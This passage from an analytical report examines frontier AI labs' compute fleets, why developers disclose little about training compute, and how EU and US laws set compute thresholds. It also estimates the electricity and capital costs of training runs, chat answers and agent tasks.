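With a delay of one quarter, 80 per cent of the chips sold are running, and with two quarters, 63 per cent are. The formula assumes that every chip waits equally long. If some start within days and others sit in storage for a year, more of the newest chips will be running than the formula predicts from the average delay.

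Sales figures show who bought the chips, but the buyers may not be the users. Nvidia's accounts record the chips OpenAI uses as sales to cloud companies or their suppliers. Nvidia has said only that an "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud services.

For Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Epoch AI has to work down from the parent company's chips:

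| Step | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips Google owned at the end of 2025 | 4.98 million H100e |
| Share in operation | 69% |
| Share of those used for DeepMind's research and models | 46% |
| DeepMind's fleet | 1.58 million H100e |

Google has said that about half of its AI computing power went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI had to estimate how much of each half was for DeepMind, because the cloud business serves Gemini to companies but also rents chips to other developers. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, so DeepMind could have had more computing power than OpenAI or only slightly more than half as much.

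The world total is still a useful check. If 70 to 80 per cent of the world's 18 million H100e were running, OpenAI's 1.74 million would be 12 to 14 per cent of the working supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* gives 10 to 15 per cent.

### How a developer divides its fleet

OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Half of its estimated fleet at the end of the year would be about 870,000 H100e. Anthropic spent 60 per cent of its 2025 computing budget on R&D, if the figures of $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for other computing are right.

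OpenAI spent most of its R&D computing budget for 2024 on experiments, basic research and generating training data. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about $500 million out of $5 billion.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested whether other companies follow the same pattern. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), had disclosed their R&D computing costs when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu added up the cost of training each company's released models and compared the total with those disclosed costs, allowing one quarter between spending and release. They estimated each model's training cost by converting its training compute into chip-hours and multiplying by an hourly price.

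Training Z.ai's GLM-4.5 took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run would have cost about $10 million on H800s at 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, or 5 per cent of Z.ai's R&D spending. Including the company's other models raises the share to 12.3 per cent.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D computing (millions) | $5,000 | $141 | $216 |
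| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that a company behind the leaders can copy what works and skip some experiments, but Z.ai's share does not. The difference may also come from the uncertain training cost of MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, which could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent, but that is too low because the R&D bill would still include work on them.

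Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the article and 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix. Lower utilisation would make the final runs more expensive and raise their share of spending. But that share would have to more than double at MiniMax, and roughly quadruple at Z.ai, to exceed half.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because developers work harder to keep the chips busy during them. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers look for errors, and the company still pays for those hours.

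The training of GPT-6 Astra shows how a run can need a huge cluster yet use only a small share of a company's annual computing capacity. Its 100,000 chips were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If the run lasted 109 days, it used as much chip time as 75,000 H100s running for a year. That is about 4 per cent of what the end-2025 fleet could provide in a year, and OpenAI's fleet has grown since.

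Anthropic has published a different division of its R&D computing. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures of AI development and gave the company's own results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D computing between 13 and 20 July.

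A single week may be unrepresentative, since a large training run could lower the share while it lasted. The share is also a poor measure of how much effort Anthropic puts into safety. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a leading model.

Anthropic published the percentage but not the total, so converting it to a number of chips requires an outside estimate of the fleet. If R&D still used 60 per cent of a fleet of at least 1.19 million H100e, safety work would have had the equivalent of at least 43,000 H100s that week.

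Anthropic argues that computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Checking the 6 per cent would still require access to the company's records. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the proposal, explains that outside checkers would need the category definitions and would have to take a random sample of the work and rerun the classifier that sorts it. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data for this kind of check.

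## Why developers disclose little, and what the law requires

Papers on new AI models used to list the chips and the training time, which other researchers needed to repeat the work. The table shows the hardware reported in four well-known papers and what OpenAI published for GPT-4.

| Model | Developer | Year | Chips | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | 2012 | 2 Nvidia GTX 580s | 5 to 6 days |
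| Transformer (larger version) | Google | 2017 | 8 Nvidia P100s | 3.5 days |
| BERT (larger version) | Google | 2018 | 64 Google TPUs | 4 days |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 6,144 Google TPUs for most of the run | about 64 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | no figure | no figure |

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020 disclosed less than the earlier papers. It named the type of chip, the V100, and the total compute, but not the number of chips. In the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. Its reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. Two months later, Google withheld the size of its PaLM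 2 model, although it had published the size of PaLM a year earlier.

### Transparency scores

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, such as whether a company discloses the hardware and energy it used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

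| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The 17-point fall is largely because the researchers scored a different set of companies. In 2025 they added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, none of which scored above 32, and dropped several companies that had scored well. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from 55 to 49. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, gained points, while the average for the other seven fell from 54 to 39.

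Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers also changed the indicators and raised the standard for several, so a company could lose points while publishing as much as before. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

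Some companies have disclosed less over time. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy for its main model, but in 2025 it disclosed neither figure.

A company's overall score is a poor guide to what it publishes about compute, because most of the indicators cover other subjects, such as data and usage policies. DeepSeek scored 32 although it published the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3. Counting the models that have a compute figure is a more direct measure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found a figure, sometimes an outside estimate, for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) shows a timeline of leading models, and no developer on it reported compute directly. Almost none of the models from the past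 year have even an estimate.

### Competition

Training compute can help a rival because it combines with other clues. The price and speed of a model give a rough idea of its active parameters. Dividing its training compute by six times that number then gives a rough count of training tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a published total of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

(6 × 10²⁵) ÷ (6 × 100 × 10⁹) = 10¹⁴ tokens

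A rival planning to use 30 trillion tokens would learn that a competitor had used about 100 trillion. It could also estimate that the run cost roughly $84 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation. Both estimates are rough for a recent model, because a single compute total combines pre-training and reinforcement learning.

A developer may show research information to an outside evaluator but withhold it from the public to keep it from rivals. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR could talk to the company's researchers and see internal measurements from training, as well as how models not yet released had scored on benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the main conclusions, but Anthropic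 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on the assessment, that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

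Because of the redactions, readers can't examine much of the evidence they would need to judge how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which is a question of public importance. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

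Anthropic accepted that drawback, which suggests it takes the competitive risk seriously. But the case better supports keeping research methods secret than keeping compute totals secret. METR was able to publish its conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. A month later, Anthropic itself stated that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Anthropic also disclosed little about an earlier advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes the company's explanation of an unusually large gain in capability. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research rather than help from AI, but withheld the details as "research-sensitive" and gave more of them to external reviewers. It conceded that these details were its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly.

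The competitive argument for secrecy weakens as a model ages. OpenAI has still not published GPT-4's hardware or training compute more than three years after its release, even though rivals have built better models. If competition were the only concern, developers could publish these figures after a delay.

Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that the public has a strong interest in knowing how much compute AI companies use. AI progress comes partly from more compute and partly from better methods. Chip factories, power plants and grid connections take years to build, so progress that depends on compute could slow down when these run short. Progress from better methods doesn't face these limits. Without compute figures, people outside the companies can't tell how much each has contributed, so they can't tell how quickly governments may have to react.

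### Safety and security

OpenAI did not explain in the GPT-4 report how withholding hardware details would make anyone safer. One possible concern is that the details would help others build dangerous models. A compute total would help very little, because a competitor could use it to plan a budget but not to design the model or prepare the data.

Another concern is physical security, since a thief or saboteur might want to know which building holds a model. A FLOP total doesn't identify a building, and the locations of many large sites are already public through permits, satellite images and company announcements. Network layouts and security controls are more sensitive, but nobody needs them to calculate training compute.

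By 2026 OpenAI was also citing safety as a reason to publish. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, released measurements of how well OpenAI's models predict text. He acknowledged that the data gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he considered the need for shared safety measures across the industry more urgent.

### Motives the companies have not given

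Outsiders suggest several other motives, mostly on circumstantial evidence. Many developers may stay silent because nobody rewards them for publishing. Wan and colleagues think large developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of their index. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on data, compute and other inputs, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

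Confidentiality clauses in contracts with chip makers and cloud companies may also stop a developer from revealing prices, delivery dates or the number of chips it rents, but a FLOP total contains none of this information. Suppliers don't always want secrecy either. Nvidia's chief executive publicised the number and type of chips behind GPT-6 Astra.

Developers may also have investors in mind when they decide what to disclose. Investors might worry about the cost if a compute figure is high, or ask why the company needs so many more chips if it is low. Anthropic's 10²⁶ statement raised the second question, because a run of that size would cost a tiny fraction of what the company spends on computing in a year. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need enormous amounts of compute. Developers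 can also brief investors privately, as OpenAI did in its memo about Anthropic's capacity, so investors may know more than the public does.

A developer might also hide its compute to avoid a law that applies above a certain number of FLOP. Secrecy would make a violation harder for outsiders to notice, though the law would still apply. Anthropic is a counterexample, because since June 2026 it has called for the compute threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bring more of its own models under the rules.

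A more practical obstacle is the lack of an agreed way to count FLOP. Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's article, predicted that companies would count differently and that their figures would not be comparable. He also objected that a FLOP on an old chip is not worth the same as one on a new system. Companies do have to decide how to treat attention, number formats and data written by other models. But most of these choices change the total by a factor of two or less, while an outside estimate can be wrong by a factor of 30. Even inconsistent figures would therefore be much better than outside estimates, particularly if each developer stated what it had counted.

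### Why some figures become public

Companies that publish numbers for marketing tend to choose ones that make them look big. OpenAI gave Astra's chip count around the launch, but not the length of the training run, which outsiders would need to calculate the compute.

Recruitment probably explains some of the more detailed disclosures. Meta's paper on Llama 3 and DeepSeek's papers on training and serving show prospective hires what problems they would work on, and publicly credit current staff. Both companies were also releasing their models for anyone to download, so they had less to protect.

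Developers have a reason to describe their capacity when they are raising money. OpenAI, for example, disclosed its capacity in gigawatts for three successive years. Once a company sells shares to the public, it must disclose some information. SpaceX's S-1 gave exact chip counts for Colossus 2, and MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing costs when they went public. These figures deserve more trust than social media posts because a company can face legal claims over false statements to investors.

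OpenAI and Anthropic published a different kind of figure in late 2026: the pre-training loss of their models. Developers calculate it from a model's predictions on a test text:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. If p were always 0.5, the loss would be 0.69, and if it were always 0.6, the loss would be 0.51. Perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's title, is e raised to the power of the loss.

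Pachocki published OpenAI's curve on 22 November 2026. Kaplan published Anthropic's on 4 December, describing it as a response in kind and noting that laboratories rarely share such data. 机器之心 lists values from both:

| Developer | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
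| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 |

The two companies' loss values can't be compared with each other, because loss depends on the test text and OpenAI used text from its own codebase, but the curves are informative within one company. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. According to 机器之心's account of the analysis, scores on a general capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

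A loss curve doesn't reveal training compute. Researchers often describe the relationship between the two with a formula of this kind:

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and α sets how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. Better methods reduce A. A developer can lower the loss by using more compute or by improving its methods, and the curve looks the same either way. OpenAI's acceleration could come from either, and Bachler wants compute figures in order to tell which.

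The curves still weaken the competitive case for withholding compute figures. Both companies revealed that they had unreleased models, and roughly how much better these were at predicting text than any model on sale. Publishing became easier for Anthropic once OpenAI had gone first, since neither company would then be the only one giving up information. A legal duty to publish would have a similar effect, because every developer would have to disclose at the same time.

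Voluntary figures may become less reliable once a limit depends on them. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on loss limits and not go below them until they understood their models better. Kaplan replied that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing how it ends pre-training, because customers don't pay for low loss. Reinforcement learning could then recover the lost performance. Training compute is harder to distort this way if an auditor can see the chip logs.

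### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would perform that much computation in about 28 hours.

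The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, and can change the threshold as technology develops. It must publish a list of the models in this class. A model's presence on the list would suggest that it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but would not show how much more.

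The Act settles some of the disputed definitions. Its preamble counts compute from all activities meant to improve a model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Act's definition of a floating-point operation doesn't distinguish between number formats, so a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

Separate documentation duties also apply to general-purpose models below the threshold. Developers must record the computing resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP, along with the training time and the energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computing resources if they don't know it. Free and open-source models are exempt from these duties unless they pose systemic risk.

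The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the documentation, and must protect trade secrets in it. Businesses that build products on a model get a different set of information, including the model's architecture and number of parameters but not its training compute or energy use. The Act gives the public no right to see either set. The main document a developer must publish is a summary of the model's training data.

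The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how to calculate the compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, or count operations, for which the guidelines give the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Other methods are acceptable. The reported figure must be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the developer's best judgement.

A developer with its own records should be able to meet that margin. For both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, the two calculations differ by less than 20 per cent. Outsiders would rarely meet it, since even Epoch AI's best confidence grade allows a factor of three.

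A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but it may be unable to find out that figure because the original developer keeps it secret. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

These duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but left the 10²⁵ presumption in place.

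### American rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a report on it, including its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require developers to publish the amount of compute. It also allows them to redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction as far as they can and keep the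 unredacted text for five years.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The version legislators passed in June covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs. The amendments kept the compute threshold but replaced the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test for large developers. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

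At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the same number. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, who would have had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The order did not specify a number format, so the cluster threshold could have meant about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits. The reports would have gone to the government, not the public. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

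| | Threshold (operations) | Dates | Who gets compute figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | From August 2025 for new models | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | From January 2026 | No duty to report a figure |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | From January 2027 | No duty to report a figure |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | October 2023 to January 2025 | Federal government, for large clusters |

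In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so whether those laws stand depends on the courts and Congress. None of the four measures in the table requires developers to publish their training compute, and in December 2026 Bachler was still arguing that companies should have to.

Fixed thresholds can become too broad as training compute grows. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its projections ranged from 10 models in a more cautious scenario to 80 in a more aggressive one. Epoch counted models that share a training run as one, so a law that counts every released version separately would cover more.

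Compute thresholds can also become too narrow. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, California doesn't require a frontier-model report for them, even though some advanced the state of the art. Anthropic remains subject to the law if it has trained any model above the threshold. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, as AI makes research more productive. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, as Anthropic proposes, would cover more of these models now, but further efficiency gains could let developers train equally capable models below the new limit.

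## What the hardware uses in electricity and money

The power a cluster needs depends on the number of chips, the power each one draws, and the equipment around them:

facility power = chips × watts per chip × server overhead × network overhead × PUE

Epoch AI gives values for GB200 systems at full load. A complete server draws 1.53 times as much as its GPUs, because it also has CPUs, memory and internal links. Switches between the racks and other shared equipment raise the total by a factor of 1.14. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment, adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts it at 1.4 at peak. Each GPU draws about 1,200 watts, so for 100,000 of them:

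| | Multiply by | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | – | 120 |
| Complete servers | 1.53 | 184 |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 1.14 | 209 |
| Whole data centre at peak | 1.4 | 293 |

The GPUs themselves use only 41 per cent of the total.

PUE is the least certain of these factors. The value of 1.4 describes a site at maximum load, which matters when a developer decides how large a grid connection to build. Yearly averages are lower. Epoch AI uses 1.14 in a cost model of AI data centres, and its database of AI models uses 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's disclosures. With those averages, the same cluster would draw 226 to 238 megawatts.

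The database also uses a different server overhead, 1.82, which Epoch AI calculated from an eight-chip H100 server, and has no separate factor for the network. For 100,000 GB200s, that method gives 236 megawatts, which is close to the 238 above only because the higher server overhead happens to offset the factors that are left out or set lower.

### The energy of a training run

Multiplying power by time gives energy. If GPT-6 Astra's training took 109 days (2,616 hours), the length implied by the estimate of its training compute, then at a PUE of 1.14:

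238 megawatts × 2,616 hours ≈ 623,000 megawatt-hours, or 623 gigawatt-hours

An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, so the run would have used as much electricity as 59,000 households do in a year.

This total assumes that all the equipment drew its full rated power throughout. Chips draw less while they wait for data or while a run restarts after a failure. Epoch AI's cost model assumes that a data centre uses 71 per cent of its IT capacity on average, which would lower the total to about 440 gigawatt-hours. Developers keep chips busier in a large training run than in most other work, so the true figure for a 109-day run is probably between that and the full-power total. The length of the run makes a bigger difference, since 180 days at full power would take about 1,030 gigawatt-hours.

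The next table applies the same method to three older models. It assumes 926 watts of IT power for an A100 and 1,453 for an H100 or H800, based on Epoch AI's server figures. GPT-4's chip-hours come from the leaked count of 25,000 A100s and a run of 95 days.

| | Chip-hours (millions) | Gigawatt-hours, including cooling | Training FLOP per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57 | 60 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |
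| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 | 51 | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 262 | 623 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Astra used about 45 times as much training compute as GPT-4 but only about ten times as much energy, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The cluster's IT power rose from about 23 to 209 megawatts in three and a half years, growing by a factor of 1.9 each year. That fits Ostrovsky's statement that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

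Comparisons with towns and households can mislead when it is unclear which kinds of energy they count. Ostrovsky writes that training Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Their homes would use only about 17 gigawatt-hours of electricity in that time, while a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 580 gigawatt-hours, including cooling. The comparison therefore presumably covers all the energy Americans use, including fuel for transport, heating and industry, which is roughly twenty times as much per person as household electricity.

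### The energy of one answer

In August 2025, Google published the most detailed measurement of electricity use by a developer. It found that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a 10-watt light bulb uses in a minute and a half. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, attributes 58 per cent of this to the AI chips and 10 per cent to spare machines that sit idle in case of failures or sudden demand. The rest goes to the CPUs and memory that support the chips, and to cooling and other overheads.

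Google also gave a figure of 0.10 watt-hours, which counts only the active AI chips. This is lower than 0.24 partly because it leaves out other equipment and partly because Google sampled busy machines in its most efficient data centres.

Both figures cover only text and exclude training the model, manufacturing the hardware, and running the internet connection and the user's device. If a few users send very long documents, the average prompt uses more energy than the median one, so multiplying the median of 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would underestimate Google's total.

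OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a similar number in June 2025, 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, but did not explain how the company calculated it. Bahi lists five independent estimates for ordinary chat services, including these two, ranging from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is higher partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. An often-repeated estimate of 3 watt-hours dates from 2023.

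DeepSeek's serving data provide another check. In February 2025, a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt took about 0.52 chip-seconds on its H800s. At full power and a PUE of 1.14:

0.52 seconds × 1,453 watts × 1.14 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 0.24 watt-hours

The exact match with Google's figure is a coincidence, since the models, chips and prompts differ, but it supports the rough size of the estimate. By the same method, an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 2.5 watt-hours. Bahi's central value for reasoning answers is 4.7 watt-hours, with a range from 1.1 to 34.

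These figures go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies that it started at about 8 watt-hours. Developers have since introduced new models and chips, while longer reasoning raises the energy used per answer.

### Why agents use far more

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading a file, writing code, running a test and deciding what to do next. Each step sends another request to the model, which includes the earlier conversation, the files the agent has read and the output of its tools.

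*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The median request from its coding agent had 68,000 tokens of context, compared with 750 to 1,050 for chat. Results for about 63,000 of those tokens were already cached, so the chips had to process only the other 5,000. They still had to read the cached results while generating the answer.

Bahi's database includes one analyst's estimates of the energy per million tokens: 1,950 watt-hours for output, 390 for new input and 39 for cached input. Applying them to typical requests shows where the energy goes:

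| | Chat request | Coding-agent request |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 90 | 247 |
| New input tokens | 900 | 5,000 |
| Cached input tokens | none | 63,000 |
| Energy for output (watt-hours) | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Energy for new input | 0.35 | 1.95 |
| Energy for cached input | – | 2.46 |
| Total | 0.5 | 4.9 |

An agent request uses about nine times as much energy as a chat request, and one task can take dozens of agent requests. Thirty would use about 150 watt-hours, which is also Bahi's central estimate for an agent task. That estimate has a range of 60 to 290 watt-hours and comes from one person's usage logs, so it is much less reliable than the figures for chat.

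Cached input is the main uncertainty, because no provider discloses how much energy reading it takes. One of the analyses Bahi uses varies this energy from 1 to 25 per cent of the energy for new input. That range would put the table's total for one agent request between 2.7 and 8.6 watt-hours. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), a study of agents in software engineering, found that cached context made up 94.8 per cent of the tokens they processed. The context grew 5.3-fold over a session but 1.4-fold within a task, so starting a new session for each task might save energy.

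Agents can also leave GPUs idle but still drawing power, such as while a test runs on a CPU. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured this on Blackwell GPUs and found that an agent working alone used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. A commercial provider can use the idle time for other users' requests, so the difference in a live service should be much smaller.

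Agents could therefore draw far more power from the grid than chatbots. By Bahi's calculation, a billion chat answers a day at 0.34 watt-hours each need an average of 14 megawatts. If a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, the agents would need about 63 gigawatts, close to the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026. That level of use is hypothetical, and efficiency would probably improve before agents became so common.

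### AI's share of data-centre electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is 1,000 gigawatt-hours), according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The IEA put their 2024 use at 415 terawatt-hours, around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. In April 2025 it projected that they would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. By November 2026 it had raised the projection to 1,000, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

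Most data-centre electricity still goes to work other than AI, such as storing files, running websites and processing payments. The research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use 31 per cent of the total in 2026, or about 175 of 565 terawatt-hours, which is an average of 20 gigawatts. The totals are also estimates, and Gartner's figure for 2025, 447 terawatt-hours, was about 8 per cent below the IEA's.

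Chip sales suggest a similar amount. The roughly 18 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 19 gigawatts of IT power at full load, assuming the same mix of chips as in OpenAI's fleet. Not all of them were running, but companies installed many more during 2026.

Astra's 109-day training run accounts for about 0.1 per cent of Gartner's total for 2026. OpenAI's whole fleet, which had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, would use about 30 times as much energy as that run if it operated at full power for a year.

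The effects are larger where data centres cluster. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028, according to a government-funded study that Bahi cites. Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Ostrovsky reports that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centres, while some analysts blame flawed demand forecasts.

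### The capital cost of a gigawatt

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The gigawatt here is IT power, enough for about 480,000 GB200 chips. Other published costs range from about $30 billion to $44 billion, partly because a gigawatt can refer to different things:

| One gigawatt of | Capital cost |
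|---|---|
| Server power | $44 billion |
| IT power | $38 billion |
| Total facility power | about $30 billion |

The first and last figures come from Epoch AI's work on individual sites. The overheads in the power formula explain nearly all the difference. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and dividing that by 1.4 gives $27.6 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

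Of the $44 billion, $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to buildings, land, and electrical and cooling equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a similar split by the investment research firm Bernstein, which assigns close to a third of the total to mechanical and electrical systems. Generators and turbines account for about 6 per cent, transformers 5 per cent and cooling 4 per cent.

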